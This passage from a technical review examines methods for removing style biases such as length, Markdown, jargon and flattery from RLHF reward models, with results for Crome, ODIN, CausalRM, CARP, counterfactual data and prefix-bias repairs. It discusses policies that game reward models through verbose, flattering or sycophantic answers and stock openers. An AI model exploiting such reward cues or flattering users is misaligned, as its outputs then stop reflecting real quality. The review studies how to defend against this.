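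Results with better preference data also suggest that much of Crome's gain comes from adding knowledge that the original pairs lacked. UltraFeedback has relatively few safety prompts. When Srivastava and colleagues trained on 20,000 Skywork pairs instead, the ordinary reward model already scored 88.7% on Safety. Crome's lead over RRM in that category shrank from 12.4 points to 1.2, and its lead on the RewardBench average shrank from 5.3 points to 1.8. On reWordBench the lead was 1.9 points. The remaining advantage is better evidence for Crome's design than the part that disappeared.

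Cost does not explain the difference. The Gemini calls cost about $120, and training the reward model about $300. When Srivastava and colleagues gave RRM 25% or 50% more data to compensate for the cost of these calls, its RewardBench average stayed between 82.5% and 82.8%. But the added data was ordinary and included nothing from Gemini. A more informative control would have Gemini write and label the same number of ordinary pairs, without listing qualities or editing them one at a time.

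The Crome paper includes one control on the choice of qualities, which replaces Gemini's lists with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench dropped considerably. This is unsurprising, because a reward model trained to prefer answers with "better" emoji or length learns the biases that Crome is meant to remove.

Liu and colleagues make the edits in DynaCF with rules for simple substitutions and normalisation, so the improvement on RM-Bench can't come from a rewriter's knowledge. They also require edits to mathematics and code to preserve elements such as numbers. But someone has to write the rules, so the edits can only change surface cues that a developer has already thought of.

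## Training objectives that penalise dependence on style

Augmentation changes the training pairs and leaves the loss mostly as it was. Researchers can instead keep the pairs and add a term to the loss that grows when the reward model's scores depend on style. This takes no new preference labels, but the method needs a way to separate style from quality. Older methods use a label for the style feature, such as each response's token count. Some newer ones try to infer the distinction from the data.

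### A separate outlet for length

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a separate, smaller network to model length bias. They trained it together with the main reward network on the same pairs and multiplied the two outputs to predict the label, a technique called product of experts. The main network had 7 billion parameters and the small one had 560 million. Random noise added to the small network's input obscured the meaning of each response but preserved its length. If the small network captures the effect of length, rewarding length in the main network as well does little to improve the combined prediction. The researchers used only the main network for PPO.

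The method modestly reduced the correlation between score and length, from 0.39 to 0.30 with one base model and from 0.18 to 0.15 with another. In one comparison, PPO responses were 15% shorter than with an ordinary reward model but still 14% longer than before PPO. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not remove the bias completely. Their loss does not refer to length, so the second network can learn anything that is easy to learn. A 7.1-billion-parameter version of this network predicted the labels with 66.7% accuracy, almost as well as the main network (67.5%), so it had probably learned a good deal about content too.

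Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, named the feature explicitly. Their reward model is a single network with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen response's lead, $L$ for the number of tokens, $\rho$ for the correlation across a batch, and $w_Q$ and $w_L$ for the weights that produce the two outputs. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r^Q+\Delta r^L\big)+\big|\rho(r^Q,L)\big|-\rho(r^L,L)+\big|w_Q\cdot w_L\big|,$$

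with the correlation terms applied to chosen and rejected responses separately. The sum of the two scores has to predict the label. The other terms push the length score to follow length, the quality score to be uncorrelated with it, and the two sets of weights to be orthogonal. Only the quality score goes into reinforcement learning.

The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But accuracy was still 82.4% on test pairs where labellers chose the longer response and 45.4% where they chose the shorter one. Labellers chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, so these accuracies imply that the quality score favoured it in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

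A reward model can favour the longer answer to every prompt even when score and length are nearly uncorrelated across a batch, because the batch mixes responses to many prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 tokens and another has answers of 500 and 550, and in each case the shorter answer scores 1 and the longer one 2. The correlation between score and length is only 0.11, although the longer answer scores higher both times. The correction still helped. When *ODIN* compared policies at similar lengths, both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the ones trained with the quality score.

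Correlation also misses curved relationships. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero although length determines the score. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* therefore trains a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone. It then penalises the correlation between the score and that prediction, switching between training the small network and training the reward model every eight steps. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped.

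With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the method was right on 73.6% of pairs where the longer response had won and 65.7% of the others. ODIN was right on 78.6% and 59.5%. By the same calculation as before, the method favoured the longer response in about 57% of pairs, close to the labellers' 58%. Policies trained by DPO on the method's labels had a length-controlled win rate of 62.2%, compared with 58.9% with ODIN and 58.6% with the ordinary reward model. The paper acknowledges that people may truly prefer longer answers in some tasks, in which case zero correlation is the wrong target.

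### Matching the bins

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, generalised the penalty to any feature that someone can label. They start from Veitch and colleagues' result that, for most preference data, a counterfactually invariant score must be statistically independent of the nuisance variable. To push a reward model towards independence, they sort responses into bins by the feature, such as ranges of length, and penalise differences in reward between the bins.

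The measure of difference is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares the averages of many functions over two groups and takes the largest gap it can find within a limited family of functions. In practice, researchers compute it with a kernel $k(u,v)$, which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they grow apart. If $u$ and $u'$ are random draws from group $P$, and $v$ and $v'$ from group $Q$, then

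$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(u,u')+\mathbb{E}\,k(v,v')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v).$$

This is the average similarity within each group minus twice the similarity between them. With $P_m$ for the distribution in bin $m$, the full loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues describe $P_m$ as the distribution of the network's internal representations, although their printed loss uses the scores. Matching the representations is stricter, because scores computed from them will then match too.

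Suppose there are two bins, short and long, each with two responses, and the representation is a single number. With the kernel $e^{-(u-v)^2/2}$, the penalty works out as follows.

| Short responses | Long responses | Difference in averages | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the average similarity is 0.803 within each bin and 0.587 between them, which gives $0.803+0.803-2\times0.587=0.432$. In the middle row, the bins have equal averages, so a penalty on correlation would not apply, but MMD is still above zero because their spreads differ.

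This version of the penalty, which Wang and colleagues call unconditional, can mistake a difference in quality for length bias when length and quality are correlated. For example, a reward model might give every chosen response a 1 and every rejected one a 0, whatever their length. If 80% of long responses and 20% of short ones were chosen, the average rewards for the long and short bins are 0.8 and 0.2, and the penalty counts the gap as bias. The conditional version compares bins separately within the chosen and rejected responses, so its penalty on this model is zero.

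To test for sycophancy, the researchers used questions in which the user hesitantly suggests the correct answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. After PPO, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. Veitch and colleagues' rule would predict this order, because the label existed before the researchers added the phrase.

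The size of the improvement is hard to judge. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its responses, independently each time, would produce 50 out of 50 for only 22% of prompts. (Another sentence in the paper describes the criterion as any of the 50 responses, which would make the result far more impressive.)

The length results appear only in plots. Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies, using 10, 20 and 30 bins and several penalty strengths. They compared these with 56 policies trained using an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Both versions gave better win rates than the baseline, and stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. With 30 bins, a batch of 128 pairs has fewer than nine responses per bin, and the conditional version halves that, so the estimates must be noisy.

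The conditional version sometimes does worse than the unconditional one. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, policies trained with the conditional version were right about 59% of the time, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the unconditional version. On restaurant and shoe reviews, the conditional version was on average the most accurate of the three. Wang and colleagues leave the reason to future work, and a developer would have to try both.

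### When nobody has labelled the style

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, worked out when a method could do without the label. They assume that hidden variables, some spurious and some not, generate each text. They prove that a model can recover the non-spurious variables if a surrogate for the spurious feature is available, such as length, and everything spurious shifts enough as the surrogate varies. Two different values of the surrogate can be enough. But they define the non-spurious variables as those independent of the surrogate, so if complete answers tend to be longer, the method treats completeness as spurious and discards it.

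Without a surrogate, their proof relies on differences between labellers. In their example, one labeller's judgements depend on variables 1 to 4 and another's on variables 3 to 5, so the model keeps 3 and 4, the two they share. This works only if every labeller responds to all the variables that should count and no spurious variable influences every labeller. Ng and colleagues say that a spurious feature everyone likes is indistinguishable from a true cause of quality. Length may well be such a feature. Their experiments cover only the case with a surrogate.

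### Splitting the representation

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, attempt the unlabelled case with a single set of preference pairs. Their model, CausalRM, takes the language model's final internal state and encodes it as two vectors. One, $z^c$, has 128 numbers and is meant to hold what matters for the reward. The other, $z^{nc}$, has 512 and is meant to hold the rest, such as length and tone. The score depends only on $z^c$. The loss is

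$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+0.001\,\big(\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\mathrm{KL}}+\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\mathrm{KL}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}\big)-0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores.
- The two KL terms pull each vector towards random noise, so that storing information in it has a cost.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing the original internal state from both vectors, which stops the encoder from simply discarding what it doesn't need.
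- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary, a small extra output that tries to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$ alone.

The adversary learns to lower its loss in predicting the label from $z^{nc}$. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to raise that loss by removing from $z^{nc}$ anything that predicts the label.

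It is unclear why this would remove a spurious feature. If longer responses usually win, length predicts the label, so the adversarial term pushes length out of $z^{nc}$. Keeping length in $z^c$ lowers the preference loss, and only the small penalty on stored information discourages it. Yang and colleagues prove that $z^c$ is recoverable under suitable conditions, but one of them is invariance, which ordinary preference data may not satisfy.

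CausalRM's test results are nonetheless good. For the length test, correct solutions to mathematics problems were sorted into bins by length, and the standard deviation of the bins' average scores was calculated. Since all the solutions were correct, an ideal reward model would give every bin the same average. For the second test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in HH-RLHF. New reward models were trained on this data and tested on pairs where 30% of the responses on each side had the phrase. In both tests, ODIN and the discrepancy penalty received a label for the feature, but CausalRM did not. InfoRM, another baseline, uses a single compressed vector and does not split it.

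| Reward model | Standard deviation across length bins | Accuracy with planted phrase, HH-RLHF | Accuracy with planted phrase, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not stated | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| InfoRM | 0.14 | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| ODIN | 0.12 | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| Discrepancy penalty | 0.09 | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 0.03 | 70.6% | 61.2% |

Training on data with the planted phrase instead of clean data lowered the ordinary model's accuracy on HH-RLHF by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7. If the researchers added the phrase to each test response independently, only one response has it in 42% of pairs. A model that always chose that response in those pairs would then drop from 70.6% to about 62%, and the ordinary model did even worse. Changing a solution's final answer moved CausalRM's score more than the baselines' scores, so its stability doesn't come from general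 insensitivity.

The comparison may be unfair to ODIN. In these mathematics data, the baseline reward models preferred shorter solutions, but ODIN's loss pushes its length score to rise with length. Unless Yang and colleagues reversed that sign, the length score could not absorb the bias. This problem does not affect the planted-phrase test, where CausalRM led both labelled methods by more than three points.

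Removing the adversary raised the standard deviation across length bins from 0.03 to 0.13 and lowered accuracy with the planted phrase by 3.3 points on HH-RLHF. The adversary therefore matters, even though its stated purpose is to clean a vector that the score never uses. Removing the KL term on that vector lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. The method seems to work for reasons that its causal description doesn't fully capture, which makes it harder to predict when it will fail.

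### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues designed their method, CARP, to detect quality instead of style. They reason that one should be able to reconstruct a prompt from a response that serves it, and that several responses to one prompt share its intention but differ in style.

They took 20,000 prompts with one response each and had three large language models write three more. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a text by a small set of active features, turned each response into a list of 192 features. A linear decoder then learned to predict the prompt's internal representation in Llama-3-8B from that list. The semantic alignment score is the prediction's squared error, so a lower score means a better match. Training on four responses per prompt gave the 87.7% accuracy on restyled answers mentioned earlier, compared with 83.3% for 80,000 prompts with one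 response each.

If $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the alignment scores of the chosen and rejected responses, the reward model's loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)+k\,(s_c-s_r)\big).$$

The decoder stays frozen during training and isn't used afterwards. If the chosen response matches the prompt better, $s_c-s_r$ is negative, which raises the loss and gives the pair more influence on training. For two responses with equal rewards, an added term of −2 raises the size of the gradient from 0.5 to 0.88, and a term of +2 lowers it to 0.12. In the limit, the reward model would learn the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the alignment score.

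For the 9-billion-parameter model, however, Lu and colleagues set $k$ to 64,000. An alignment difference of 0.0001 then changes the log-odds by 6.4, which nearly removes a pair from training or gives it full weight. Most pairs probably differ by more than that, because about 7% exceeded 0.005, the cutoff above which the researchers switch the term off. The method may therefore work mainly as a filter that ignores pairs where the decoder's output conflicts with the label. Oddly, the pairs with the strongest conflict count normally again because they exceed the cutoff. Training an ordinary reward model on only the pairs this filter keeps would show whether the filtering explains the gains.

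CARP's gains are fairly small. With the larger model, it raised the share of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM, but with a 2-billion-parameter model RRM scored 75.5% and CARP 74.5%. CARP lowered the larger model's safety score by only 1.5 points, while RRM lowered it by almost nine. In best-of-8 selection, CARP raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%, but the raw win rate stayed at 41.0%.

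Tests on rewritten answers gave clearer results. The ordinary reward model split about 25 to 75 between a lengthened answer and a version of it shortened again, while CARP split 48 to 52. In the earlier test with answers that drifted off the question, CARP preferred the on-topic version 64.2% of the time, while the ordinary model did no better than chance. Lu and colleagues note that an on-topic but false answer can still score well, since the prompt may be as easy to infer from it as from a true one.

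### Penalties compared with augmentation

The methods differ most in what a developer has to know beforehand.

| Method | Needed in advance | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two outputs, or a fitted length curve | A measurement of the feature for every response | A second output or a small network |
| Discrepancy penalty | A label that sorts responses into bins | Comparing all pairs of bins in each batch |
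| CausalRM | No style label | 6.5 hours of training instead of 6.2 |
| CARP | The assumption that quality depends on the prompt | 60,000 generated responses and under an hour of decoder training |
| RRM | The same assumption | About 3.4 times as many training pairs |
| Crome | Quality attributes, which a language model lists | About $120 of model calls for 60,000 pairs |

Penalties take little extra compute, and length penalties apply directly to answers that match their prompts. A reward model can satisfy RRM's ties by ignoring style only in irrelevant answers, but it can't satisfy a length penalty that way. However, a length penalty leaves every other cue in place. ODIN produced worse policies than RRM in both experiments that included the two methods.

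The methods differ more when style and quality are correlated. In the earlier case, each unit of quality always comes with 200 extra tokens, so any score that is independent of length is also independent of quality. A strong unconditional penalty would therefore leave the reward model with nothing to learn. The conditional penalty would allow chosen and rejected responses to score differently, but it wouldn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. CausalRM couldn't separate them either, because length and quality predict the label equally well.

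When good answers in the preference data are nearly always long, a developer needs new pairs before a penalty on length can do much good, because the penalty can't supply comparisons that the data lack. A faithful rewrite, which changes an answer's length but not its quality, adds them: a long answer that is no better, or a short one that is no worse. If the rewrite also makes the longer answer better, length and quality still go together in the new pairs, an error that a penalty can't introduce.

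## Whether the fixes carry over to features they did not target

Penalties and counterfactual pairs usually target features that a developer has named, such as length or jargon, and no list of such features is complete. A fix is therefore much more useful if it also helps beyond its target, which can mean three things. Suppose a developer has trained a reward model to stop rewarding the opening "Sure, here is the response:".

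- New wording of the same feature: whether the model also stops rewarding "Certainly! Here you go:".
- A different feature: whether it also stops rewarding bold type or flattery, which are off-target features for this repair.
- A different kind of prompt: whether a repair trained on casual chat also works on programming questions.

Removing a reward model's bias toward one feature in one setting doesn't imply that the fix carries over to other features or settings. For example, the model could learn to ignore every stock opening and still reward bold type, or it could ignore stock openings only in chat.

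Many published tests are easier than any of these. The planted-phrase tests in earlier sections used the same wording in training and testing and changed only how often the phrase appeared. Ng and colleagues likewise varied how strongly the phrase "Yes, you are right." was correlated with correct answers. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47% of the time, slightly less often than random scores (49%). Such tests can show that a method removes a known cue, but not how it affects cues that nobody planted.

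The best evidence on new wordings comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues' fix for the preference for jargon. The test queries differed from the training queries, so most of the technical terms probably differed too, and the preference still fell sharply. However, GPT-4o wrote both sets of rewrites, so the test was easier than one using jargon from another writer.

### Edited examples in text classification

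Researchers working on text classifiers encountered this problem some years earlier. In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people edit examples just enough to change the correct label. A classifier trained on 8,300 original and edited examples was right on 67.1% of edited test examples. On the same test examples, a classifier trained on 8,300 unedited examples was right on 55.4%, and one trained on 500,000 unedited examples was right on 64.3%.

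Early tests on other domains were also encouraging. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) found that adding noise to the passages people edited hurt classifiers more than adding it elsewhere, which suggests the edits picked out words that matter. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) reports better accuracy on new domains and mixed results on the original one.

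But in the 2019 results, training on edited premises gave 50.1% accuracy on edited hypotheses, compared with 59.5% from training on half as many unedited examples. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why this can happen, using an example whose premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the premise. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis a contradiction.

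In this pair, every word except the verb appears once under each label, so only the verb predicts the label. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to ignore spurious words that nobody edited, but it also learns to ignore "two", so it fails when someone changes "two" to "three".

Joshi and He prove a version of this for a linear classifier. Suppose that genuine and spurious features are equally strong in the training data and have unit variance, and let $a$ be the share of the genuine signal that the edits change. On test data where the spurious features carry no information, the average squared gap between the classifier's output and an ideal classifier's output is

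$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}\ \text{ with edits, and }\ \frac{1}{6}\ \text{ without.}$$

If the edits cover a quarter of the genuine signal, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 without any edits. The two are equal when the edits cover half. (The paper puts the break-even point at 0.767, which doesn't seem to follow from its formulas.)

In one study, researchers sorted human edits by type, trained classifiers on one type and tested them on the others. A classifier trained on inserted words was right on 79.3% of new insertions, compared with 74.9% for one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On edits that added or removed a negation, the classifier trained on insertions was right 55.0% of the time, and the one trained on ordinary examples 69.3%. On this dataset, training on one type of edit lowered accuracy on unseen types in 11 of 15 comparisons.

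On a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, training with edited data raised accuracy on unseen types in 10 of 12 cases. This is possibly because edits made up only 7% of the training set, compared with half on the first dataset, so the model could still learn the features that the edits left alone from ordinary examples. The tasks also differ, so this explanation is only a guess, but it favours mixing counterfactual pairs into ordinary preference data over training on them alone.

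Accuracy on another dataset also rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed. Stronger base models gained less from the edits, which raised BERT's accuracy on that dataset from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered the better-trained RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

The edits also made an existing bias worse. Hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. This lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on test cases where the hypothesis had a negation word but was not a contradiction.

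For reward models, whether a fix carries over depends on what the rewrites change. If they change quality and leave style alone, as Crome's edits are meant to, then no style feature, identified or not, predicts the winner in the new pairs. The risk is that the model neglects qualities the edits don't cover. If the rewrites add only jargon, they don't directly counteract a bonus for bold type, and any reduction in that bonus would have to come from how the network represents the two features.

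### From race prefixes to gender prefixes

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested carry-over directly in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They put a short sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." in front of a response and measured how the reward model's preferences changed. Their main example was a Llama 2 7B reward model trained on answers from a Reddit legal advice forum, with upvotes as the labels.

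When two copies of the same answer differed only in the prefix, this model preferred "I am a woman." to no prefix 98.8% of the time and to "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. It preferred "I am black." to no prefix 99.4% of the time. The prefixes could also override differences in quality. The model matched the labels on 79% of ordinary pairs, but putting "I am a woman." in front of only the worse answer lowered that rate by 18 percentage points.

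To repair the model, Kumar and colleagues made three extra copies of each training pair, added randomly chosen prefixes to the two answers, and kept the original label. In these copies, each prefix appears on the preferred answer as often as on the rejected one. They then trained one model with race prefixes and tested it on gender prefixes, and did the reverse with another.

The repair partly carried over. Prefixes from the set the repaired model was not trained on changed its accuracy much less than they changed the unrepaired model's, but more than they changed the accuracy of a model trained on that set. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in charts. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed.

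Race and gender are different attributes, but it is debatable how far they count as different features here, because every prefix was a short sentence starting with "I am" at the beginning of the response. A model could pass by learning to ignore opening sentences of this form, which would be closer to handling a new wording than to handling a new feature. Kumar and colleagues suggest suffixes and paraphrases as future work, and either would help to show whether the model had learned more than that.

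The repair also had a side effect on answers without a prefix. The unrepaired model scored them lowest, but models trained on the matching prefixes scored them markedly higher than answers with a prefix, and scored the different prefixes about equally. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a better ability to recognise irrelevant text, which is reasonable because a sentence about the writer's race or gender adds little to most legal advice. But randomly placed prefixes give a model no reason to prefer answers without them, so this may equally be a mild overcorrection.

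Like skew, this measure ignores how large the difference in score is. The small changes in accuracy suggest that the new preference is weak.

### Corrections for length that shift other cues

A fix can also carry over to features that tend to occur with the one it targets. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* compared corrections that need no retraining. One subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character. The paper's own method finds neurons whose activity correlates with any of five features (length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the prompt) and holds them at their median values.

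The table shows accuracy on RewardBench pairs in which the correct response has less of the feature, for the larger of the two reward models that the researchers corrected.

| Correction | Length | Paragraphs | Exclamation marks | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 75.6% | 71.1% | 82.5% |
| Length penalty | 85.1% | 86.6% | 77.3% | 86.0% |
| Five-feature method | 78.0% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 83.3% |

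The length penalty improved accuracy on all four kinds of pair, most of all on paragraphs, which it didn't target. It helped there because longer responses usually have more paragraphs. But it can't have changed how much the reward model raises its score for paragraph breaks, because two responses of equal length get the same penalty, and the one with more breaks keeps whatever advantage it had. The benefit therefore disappears when the untargeted feature varies independently of length.

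A length correction can also make a reward model less accurate on features it did not target. A correction that estimates the effect of length by regression lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on the paragraph pairs from 90.7% to 87.5%. The five-feature method slightly lowered this accuracy for both reward models, although paragraphs were among its targets. The researchers suspect that the corrections interact. A policy trained with the length-penalised smaller model also used more exclamation marks (0.66 per response instead of 0.50), but a policy trained with the length-penalised larger model did not.

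These results all concern how correcting for one feature affects others, rather than whether the same method works when applied again to another feature. Sun and colleagues report that SteerRM also worked on a controlled bias unrelated to formatting. The method can therefore handle more than one bias, but its correction for Markdown does not necessarily remove any others.

### RRM and counterfactual fine-tuning side by side

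RRM is meant to work on features that nobody has named, so it is useful to compare it with a method that targets named features. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *BIASREDUCER*, while testing a method that edits only the last layer of a reward model. They fine-tuned five already trained reward models on RRM-style pairs and, separately, on counterfactual pairs for named features including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy.

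The tests were the Hard pairs from RM-Bench, the JudgeBiasBench set of biases, and 1,000 real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter response even though the longer one had at least as much Markdown. The table gives average accuracy over the five reward models.

| Reward models | RM-Bench Hard | People preferred the shorter response | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
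| RRM-style fine-tuning | 56.7% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

RRM-style fine-tuning did slightly better on average than fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs aimed at named features, which supports the claim that it works without a list of target features. But for one reward model, built on Mistral-7B, counterfactual fine-tuning produced larger gains on all three tests. For InternLM2-7B, both methods lowered accuracy on the human comparisons, RRM by 1.8 points and counterfactual pairs by 2.5.

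Some of the gains may have come from further training alone, because this comparison lacked the control runs on ordinary preference data that He and colleagues used. The tests also reward overcorrection. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100% on the human comparisons, because the researchers kept only cases where people had chosen the shorter response.

These benchmarks also don't isolate the features that the fixes did not target. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, which were both targeted. Some of JudgeBiasBench's seven parts, such as appeals to authority, cover untargeted features, but the results for the fine-tuned models are averages over all seven. BiasReducer selected its edits using the test responses, though not the labels, so its larger gains aren't a held-out result either.

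One result hints at carry-over inside the network. For the smallest reward model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy as the top feature to correct on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. The single-edit version raised accuracy on those pairs by 4.4 points, even though they differ in length and Markdown. The model's representations of these features may overlap, or the edit aimed at sycophancy may have captured something broader.

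Liu and colleagues did not test Crome. Srivastava and colleagues found that it outperformed RRM on reWordBench's altered items, which is still the closest result to a held-out-feature test of Crome. Reward models designed to resist unknown biases can also fail outright. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found in *Alignment Tampering* that RRM and two other robust reward models, InfoRM and WARM, all still gave higher scores to responses with a biased feature.

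### Other kinds of prompt

RM-Bench reports results separately for four kinds of prompt. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two kinds of fine-tuning above and for DynaCF, which gives less weight to training pairs whose scores change under small surface edits.

| Method and test pairs | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-style fine-tuning, Hard pairs | +7.3 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
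| Counterfactual fine-tuning, Hard pairs | +3.7 | +2.1 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| DynaCF, 4 billion parameters, all pairs | +5.7 | +1.9 | +0.8 | +8.2 |
| DynaCF, 8 billion parameters, all pairs | +4.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.1 |

Every figure is positive, but chat gained more than mathematics or code in every row. Even after RRM-style fine-tuning, the reward models scored the wrong answer higher in nearly two thirds of the Hard code pairs. DynaCF's training data included mathematics and code, so these aren't strict tests on new prompts. They don't test new features either, because Liu and colleagues designed DynaCF's surface edits to neutralise cues including formatting and verbosity, both of which RM-Bench varies.

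Fein and colleagues ran a stricter test. They fitted a length correction to a trained reward model on narrow data, then applied it to new prompts. On school mathematics questions with 64 candidate answers each, the absolute correlation between score and length, averaged over five reward models, fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correction therefore still worked on new questions, but there was little length bias to remove.

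A fix can also carry over from one reward model to another. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) calculates which weights on the training examples would most reduce a chosen bias. Weights calculated with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model raised the Hard accuracy of a 27-billion-parameter one from 44.3% to 57.9%. They also lowered its Easy accuracy from 87.7% to 71.7% and its RewardBench 2 score from 79.4% to 77.2%, so the drawbacks carried over too. The effect was more moderate on a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

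This seems to conflict with DynaCF, where weights calculated once before training did more harm than good. A likely reason for the difference is that *Patterning in Practice* starts from a trained reward model, which already has the bias, while DynaCF's early weights came from a model that had not yet learned any preferences.

### Testing for features nobody listed

In a fair test, the off-target features would be chosen in advance and hidden from whoever designs the repair. The inference-time study used the same five features to tune and test its method, and the paper notes that the effect on other features is unclear. A simple design is to repair one feature at a time and test each repaired model on all the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues could already run this test, since they have five separately repaired versions of each reward model and 100 test pairs for each feature.

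Testing whether a fix carries over to other features requires human judgements of the same response pairs that the reward model scores. If a fix for length bias reduces the model's preference for lists, that is an improvement only if the preference was stronger than readers' own. The pairs should include cases where people preferred the response with the feature, so that a model can't pass by always scoring that response lower. Comparison with a control model given the same amount of ordinary training would show how much of any gain comes from the fix.

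Researchers who choose test features by hand tend to pick familiar ones, such as length, Markdown and flattery. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate the search. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. A language model then removes each pattern from some examples without changing their meaning, and the system checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

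The last step matters because a model may not rely on a pattern in the data. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns that predicted labels in a natural language inference dataset, and RoBERTa relied on six. On a sentiment task, the system found no pattern that the classifier relied on. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench 2 and found patterns that predicted which response was preferred, but did not check whether any reward model used them.

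RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, starts from the reward model instead. It generates explanations of the model's preferences on a set of examples, and the researchers keep those that describe cues seemingly unrelated to quality. They then build training pairs to counter these cues. The cues are now targets and can no longer serve as a hidden test. A developer could avoid this by splitting the cues at random, repairing the model against half and testing it on the rest. Near-identical cues would have to stay in the same half, or the test would measure only whether the repair carries over to rewordings of the same cue. Even then, the test would cover only cues that a language model can notice and describe.

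## What happens when a policy is trained against a debiased reward model

Even a test on hidden features scores responses collected in advance. A policy trained against a repaired reward model writes new responses, and it writes more of whatever still scores well, however rare that was in the test set. Lamparth and colleagues call a test's fixed prompts and responses the audit distribution. They argue that a reward model can lose a bias on that distribution and training against it can still produce a policy that is no better, or worse.

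Lamparth and colleagues' main concern is reward bias substitution, in which developers stop a reward model from rewarding one spurious feature and the policy then moves towards another that the model still rewards. For example, a policy that is no longer rewarded for long answers might be rewarded for confident ones. Hedging takes words, so shorter answers are often more assertive. Research they cite also found that reward models tend to score the same response higher when it states a higher confidence.

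They measured a similar link between length and flattery in 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts. In each post, someone asked whether they were in the wrong, and other users judged that they were. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post, so a penalty on length might favour flattery. But in another study they cite, a policy trained to exploit either flattery or verbosity also showed more of the other, so removing a length bonus should reduce flattery too in that case. Correcting one bias can therefore reduce or increase another, depending on whether the two are positively or negatively correlated.

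### Five outcomes

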